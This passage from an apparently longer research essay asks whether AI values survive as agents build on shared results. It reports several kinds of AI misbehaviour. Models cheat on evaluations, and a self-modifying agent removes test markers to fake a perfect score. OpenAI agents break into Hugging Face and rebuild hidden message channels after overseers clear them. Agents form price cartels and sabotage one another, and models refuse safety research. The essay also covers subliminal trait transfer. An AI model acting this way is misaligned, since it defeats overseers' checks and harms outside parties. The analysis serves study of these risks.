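This is the clearest illustration of the reply to Millidge. The model could judge the attack correctly but did not act on that judgement, and ignorance of human values cannot explain such cases. Training to complete difficult tasks may have given the model a strong tendency to persist, which outweighed its other values during the task. People also do things in pursuit of a goal that they would condemn in a calmer moment. The result fits the values claim, but the evidence comes from one unusual scenario with some safeguards turned off.

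Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which counts against the idea that values must get worse as abilities grow. Statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output. Their values may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising when they were likely to be watched. The research on reward-seeking shows why the difference matters, since an approval-seeking model would behave best when it recognised a test.

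Cheating is a more common failure, and researchers can count it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of ability. In the cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated system, under rules that limit its methods. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or methods that the rules prohibited. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent.

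Cheating of this kind is weak evidence about whether values generalise. A model may cheat because reinforcement learning taught it to, in which case the trait that training favoured has generalised. The cheating would show a failure of values to generalise only if the model had reliably followed the rules in training. Comparing cheating rates between models would not show whether greater capability makes trained values less likely to hold, because models also differ in their training and in how much effort their makers put into preventing cheating.

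Good conduct can also generalise too far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. If the refusals came from their safety training, the caution they had learned carried over to work meant to make AI safer, much as the dampening of desire between siblings carried over to unrelated people raised together.

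## Do AI systems accumulate anything like culture, and do their values survive it?

Most experiments on trained values follow one model through one training run. But human abilities grew over many generations, as people kept and improved what earlier generations had worked out. In doing so, they created conditions unlike those in which their inherited motives had evolved. AI systems that build up knowledge for themselves could likewise create situations that their developers never thought to train them for.

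### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes holds that open-ended progress requires a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way for later ideas to build on them. Natural selection does this with genes, and science does it with theories. Byrnes says that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data.

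He thinks Pope concentrates on the first condition and neglects the others. Pope stresses that people pass on far more information than other animals do, and that language models resemble people in this respect. But a group that passes on ideas without selecting among them will pass on nonsense too.

Selection can rely on outside evidence, as when an experiment fails, or on a sense of whether an idea fits with everything else one knows. Mathematicians built their subject largely by the second method, and their judgement improved with practice. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof, can now supply outside evidence in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for philosophy, law or military strategy.

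In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not meet the full set of conditions to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake halfway through an answer, but it lost the correction when the conversation ended. People, by contrast, can permanently drop a belief they realise is wrong and leave it out of the next edition of a textbook. Byrnes allowed that unreleased models might already be changing this.

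The conditions matter for values because a learner that meets all of them keeps changing its own surroundings, as people did with contraception and video games. Byrnes connects this with Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects beliefs but not goals. For example, experiments can show whether an invention works, but not whether it is good.

### What the results of 2026 change

AI systems now generate new ideas in mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles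 Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

A proof that arrives on the third day suggests that the system was building on its earlier work, although it could also be a lucky late attempt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones for about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours turning the result into a proof that Lean could check.

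Teams of agents can also sustain a project too large for any one agent to keep track of. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the code base carried their progress from one session to the next.

Progress of this kind depends heavily on how agents store their work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that people had designed for them to store and share their work. It links mathematical statements in a single tree so that people and agents can work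 on different branches at once (DAPLab, 2026).

Anthropic later removed the special library. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, with one lead and 999 helpers, that proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours using an ordinary database and a shared file store. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the old one, and the team used a third as many tokens.

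The developers did much of the handing down in this apparent case of a second generation improving on the first. They gave the team a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. The agents did not choose what to keep from the earlier work. The model was also newer, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the inherited material. Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the September proof.

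Outside mathematics, selection is much weaker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Every version was bad, with incomprehensible screens and action too fast for human players. In another experiment, four agents had to make a choice together, such as whom to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. Most of those groups converged on what every agent already knew.

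Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started work on a game at once, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. A human population with many unusual techniques has more to select from when conditions change, but a thousand copies of one model may offer less variety than their number suggests.

So in mathematics, AI systems meet all three of Byrnes's conditions for the length of a run. In fields without a reliable way to check results, they generate many ideas but are poor at selecting the good ones. Lasting accumulation still depends mostly on developers, who decide which results to store, which to give to the next team and which to use to train the next model.

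### Inheriting human culture all at once

Human toolmakers took more than two million years to get beyond what an individual could invent, whereas a language model starts with much of what people have since written down. Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to the end of a huge waste of learning, and infers that AI has already had a similar jump because developers have no comparable waste left to eliminate.

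One of his readers draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Early humans had little culture to inherit, so a slightly better learner gained only slightly more. An AI that became good enough at telling sound arguments from poor ones could go back over everything people have written and get far more out of it. The reader compares two ten-year-olds who score 95 and 100 per cent in the same test. The difference hardly matters at that age, but the better pupil chooses better books, and by the end of university the gap is very large.

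Another participant replied that using existing models to filter or write the training text for new ones should not cause a big jump. That is reasonable if each model is only a little better at filtering than the last. The mathematical results of 2026, in which models found proofs that mathematicians had missed, give the first reader some support but don't show a sudden threshold.

AI models inherit values as well as skills from human writing. But that writing contains both moral argument and instructions for fraud, and inheriting all of it does not determine which a model will act on.

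### Stored memories and skills

An agent's memory is usually a file or database that it writes to during one task and reads from during later ones. The model's weights stay the same, so its safety training is untouched, but its behaviour can still change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improve themselves in this and other ways. One coding agent refused more than 99 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only about 54 per cent after it had built up a memory of past work. In another of their examples, a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with high ratings began to give refunds to customers who had not asked for them.

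A store of successful tasks probably contains many examples of doing what was asked and very few of declining, and it leaves out the reasons for declining. People who copy successful neighbours run a similar risk, since they may copy their neighbours' shortcuts along with their skills. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as reference material helped, but did not restore its original refusal rate.

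Agents can also store skills by changing their own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents propose changes to themselves, and the changes that score well pass to later versions. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use, where an agent reports running a program it never ran, by removing the markers the test used to detect the problem. If nobody had checked, every later version would have inherited this trick as an improvement.

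Memory files are the easiest of the channels to correct. Developers can read a file, delete it and start again with the model they had before, which nobody could do with a human tradition.

### Agents learning from one another

Agents that work side by side can pick up habits from one another within hours. In the most serious known case, a 2026 test at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents had found a way to leave messages for one another. They shared methods and called themselves a "swarm", and at least one agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same.

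Anderson thinks something like the spread of bad values happened here, but he points out that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have encouraged agents already inclined to cheat without corrupting any well-behaved ones. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. Anderson mentions a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents was easy to prevent for now, but he suspects that researchers find it hard to simulate the ideas that would catch on.

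Training may have made the agents more suggestible. OpenAI believes an important cause was teaching models to take orders from a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents in general. Human readiness to adopt a group's norms has the same weakness, because people adopt bad norms as readily as good ones.

Groups of agents can also develop bad conduct that no member started with. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

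In another experiment, groups of three agents had to translate the same program into three different languages, and no agent knew about the others. The agents assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, killed each other's processes and disguised their own code as a rival's. Yet some groups worked out what had happened, apologised in writing, cleaned up and asked a human to decide. 98 per cent of Mythos 5 groups reached a truce, whereas with two older models, most groups ended the conflict by force or did not settle it.

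The improvement is encouraging, although Anthropic found that more capable models were not reliably more peaceful. Some of the most capable models locked their rivals out first and made peace afterwards. The experiments also lasted only hours, so they show how behaviour changes under pressure from other agents, but not what a group's values would be after months of shared history.

### Models trained on other models' output

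Pope thinks AI systems' values are at greater risk if the systems keep refining their own training data than if they help design better training methods. He argues that changing the optimiser or architecture has little effect on how kind a model is, but that models get most of their values from data, so repeatedly refining that data could move their values away from what people want.

He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model on some action mainly makes similar actions more likely, and developers can inspect the data for actions they dislike. He worries more about indirect effects over several rounds, when each model learns from the previous model's output.

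Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an indirect effect of this sort in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a model prefer owls, had it write long lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The lists never mentioned owls, but the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. A model that had learned to behave badly also passed on some of that behaviour through its numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

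A little algebra shows why inspecting the data doesn't help. Suppose that the first model's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's output on the number task responds to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by *Jd*. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, moves the second model's weights by

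η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

To see whether this step points towards the first model, we multiply it by *d*:

*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|²

A square cannot be negative, so learning the numbers never moves the second model away from the first, and usually moves it closer. The direction *d* includes whatever else changed in the first model, such as its preference for owls.

The argument assumes that the two models share a starting point, and the effect mostly disappeared when they did not. In this respect the channel resembles genetic inheritance more than culture, because it works between closely related models and passes on traits that nobody can see in the message. Developers could reduce the risk by using an unrelated model to write training data, but they often have reasons not to, since a company's best source of data is usually its own latest model.

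Pope also doubts that refining data can take an AI very far without new experiments. Byrnes objects that good judgement about existing evidence often matters more than new measurements, and that thousands of published studies have yet to be read carefully. If Byrnes is right, a data-refining loop could make an AI much more capable without the burst of laboratory work that would alert people to it.

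### A model of selection among AI systems

Some AI systems get more copies, more computing power and more successors than others. If these differences depend partly on how the systems behave, then something like natural selection acts on their behaviour, whatever their developers intend. Lo and Zhao (2026) ask in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* when such selection would favour systems that benefit people.

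In their model, AI systems belong to lineages whose members share weights and equipment. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either spends everything on making more copies or does something useful for humans, which costs it a share *c* of its resources. With probability *p*, a failure hits the whole lineage at once. Humans can then restore copies, and they pick out the helpful ones with accuracy *s*. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. Let *h* be its own capacity for this divided by the humans' capacity. If humans offer no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

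*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The formula applies when *s* is above one half.

Helpfulness works here as insurance, using resources in every normal round and benefiting the lineage after a failure. Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of rounds and helping uses 5 per cent of a copy's resources. If humans always restore the right copies and the lineage cannot restore itself, the rate of helping that selection favours is 40 per cent. If humans restore the right copies only 80 per cent of the time, that rate falls to about 7 per cent. If humans always restore the right copies but the lineage has a fifth of their capacity for restoration, the rate is about 20 per cent, and it reaches zero when the lineage has just over two fifths of their capacity.

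Dependence on humans therefore leads AI systems to benefit humans only if humans can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones and the systems cannot manage without humans.

Developers can select for good behaviour for a time by refusing to deploy systems that behave badly. But judges make mistakes, so a harsh penalty also falls on some systems that behaved well. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, real compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a badly behaved system's copies. With a smaller penalty, systems do better by behaving badly, and with a larger one, the best strategy is to look well behaved without being so. Good behaviour can also decline quickly once the restrictions end. If helping reduces a system's copies by 5 per cent per round and brings no advantage, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 8 per cent of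 its original value after 50 rounds.

The model's weakest assumption is that AI systems reproduce according to their success. Companies currently decide which models to train and run, so selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c* or *h*. They also mostly assume that behaviour adjusts at once, although in their simulations it could take between 12 and 45 human generations. The model is most relevant to a future in which AI systems earn money and pay for their own computers.

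Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, comes closer to present practice by assuming that models with better scores on alignment tests have more successors. In this simulation a model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. If scores and values have a correlation of ρ, the share of beliefs that score well but do harm is initially

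1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Even with a correlation of 0.8, that is about one belief in ten. Better judges alone reduced the share of such beliefs, but test scores also fell. On their own, new test questions aimed at common harmful beliefs made matters slightly worse. The share fell without a drop in scores only when Eicher combined better judges, changing tests and a supply of new variation. Eicher did not try these measures in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

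### Does accumulation outpace correction?

In humans, culture eventually changed living conditions far faster than selection could adjust motives. Lo and Zhao's work suggests how the same thing could happen to AI systems that direct their own improvement. They simulate a population after its environment changes and count the generations it needs to recover 99 per cent of the growth it has lost. Recovery takes 145 generations on average with selection alone, 22 if individuals can pass on what they learn, and about four if they can also try ten variations of themselves in each generation and keep the best.

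This speed is dangerous if the system measures its progress wrongly. Suppose that the best policy is now to take a certain action 60 per cent of the time, but the system's test favours 55 per cent. The system will settle on 55 per cent within a handful of generations, and trying more variations will only get it there sooner. In the model, the growth it loses in each generation by being slightly wrong is

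0.6 × ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

Selection can still correct the mistake, because a rival lineage with the right behaviour grows faster by this amount. But a rival that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs roughly ln(10,000)/0.005, or 1,800, generations to catch up, and it would need even longer if the mistake slowed growth by less.

Developers can correct a model's behaviour directly instead of waiting for selection to do it. Anderson describes Claude models that lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business. Anthropic traced this behaviour partly to training meant to make the models resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model. The correction took one model generation, which is extremely fast by evolutionary standards.

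Retraining is still too slow to affect what happens inside a run. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem finished in little more than a day, and no company retrains a model in that time. Anthropic relied instead on controls that worked at the agents' speed. The agents had no internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. The OpenAI agents had weaker controls. OpenAI once cleared their messages without noticing what they were, and the agents set up the exchange again.

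Accumulation therefore already outpaces retraining, but some other forms of correction can still keep up. What agents learn in a run lasts only if somebody stores it, and developers usually control the storage. They can wipe a memory, withhold a set of lemmas or exclude a model's output from the next training run, whereas natural selection could not remove an idea from a human population. This advantage shrinks as developers let AI systems choose what to keep and what to teach their successors, unless people or independent systems check those choices as quickly as the agents make them.
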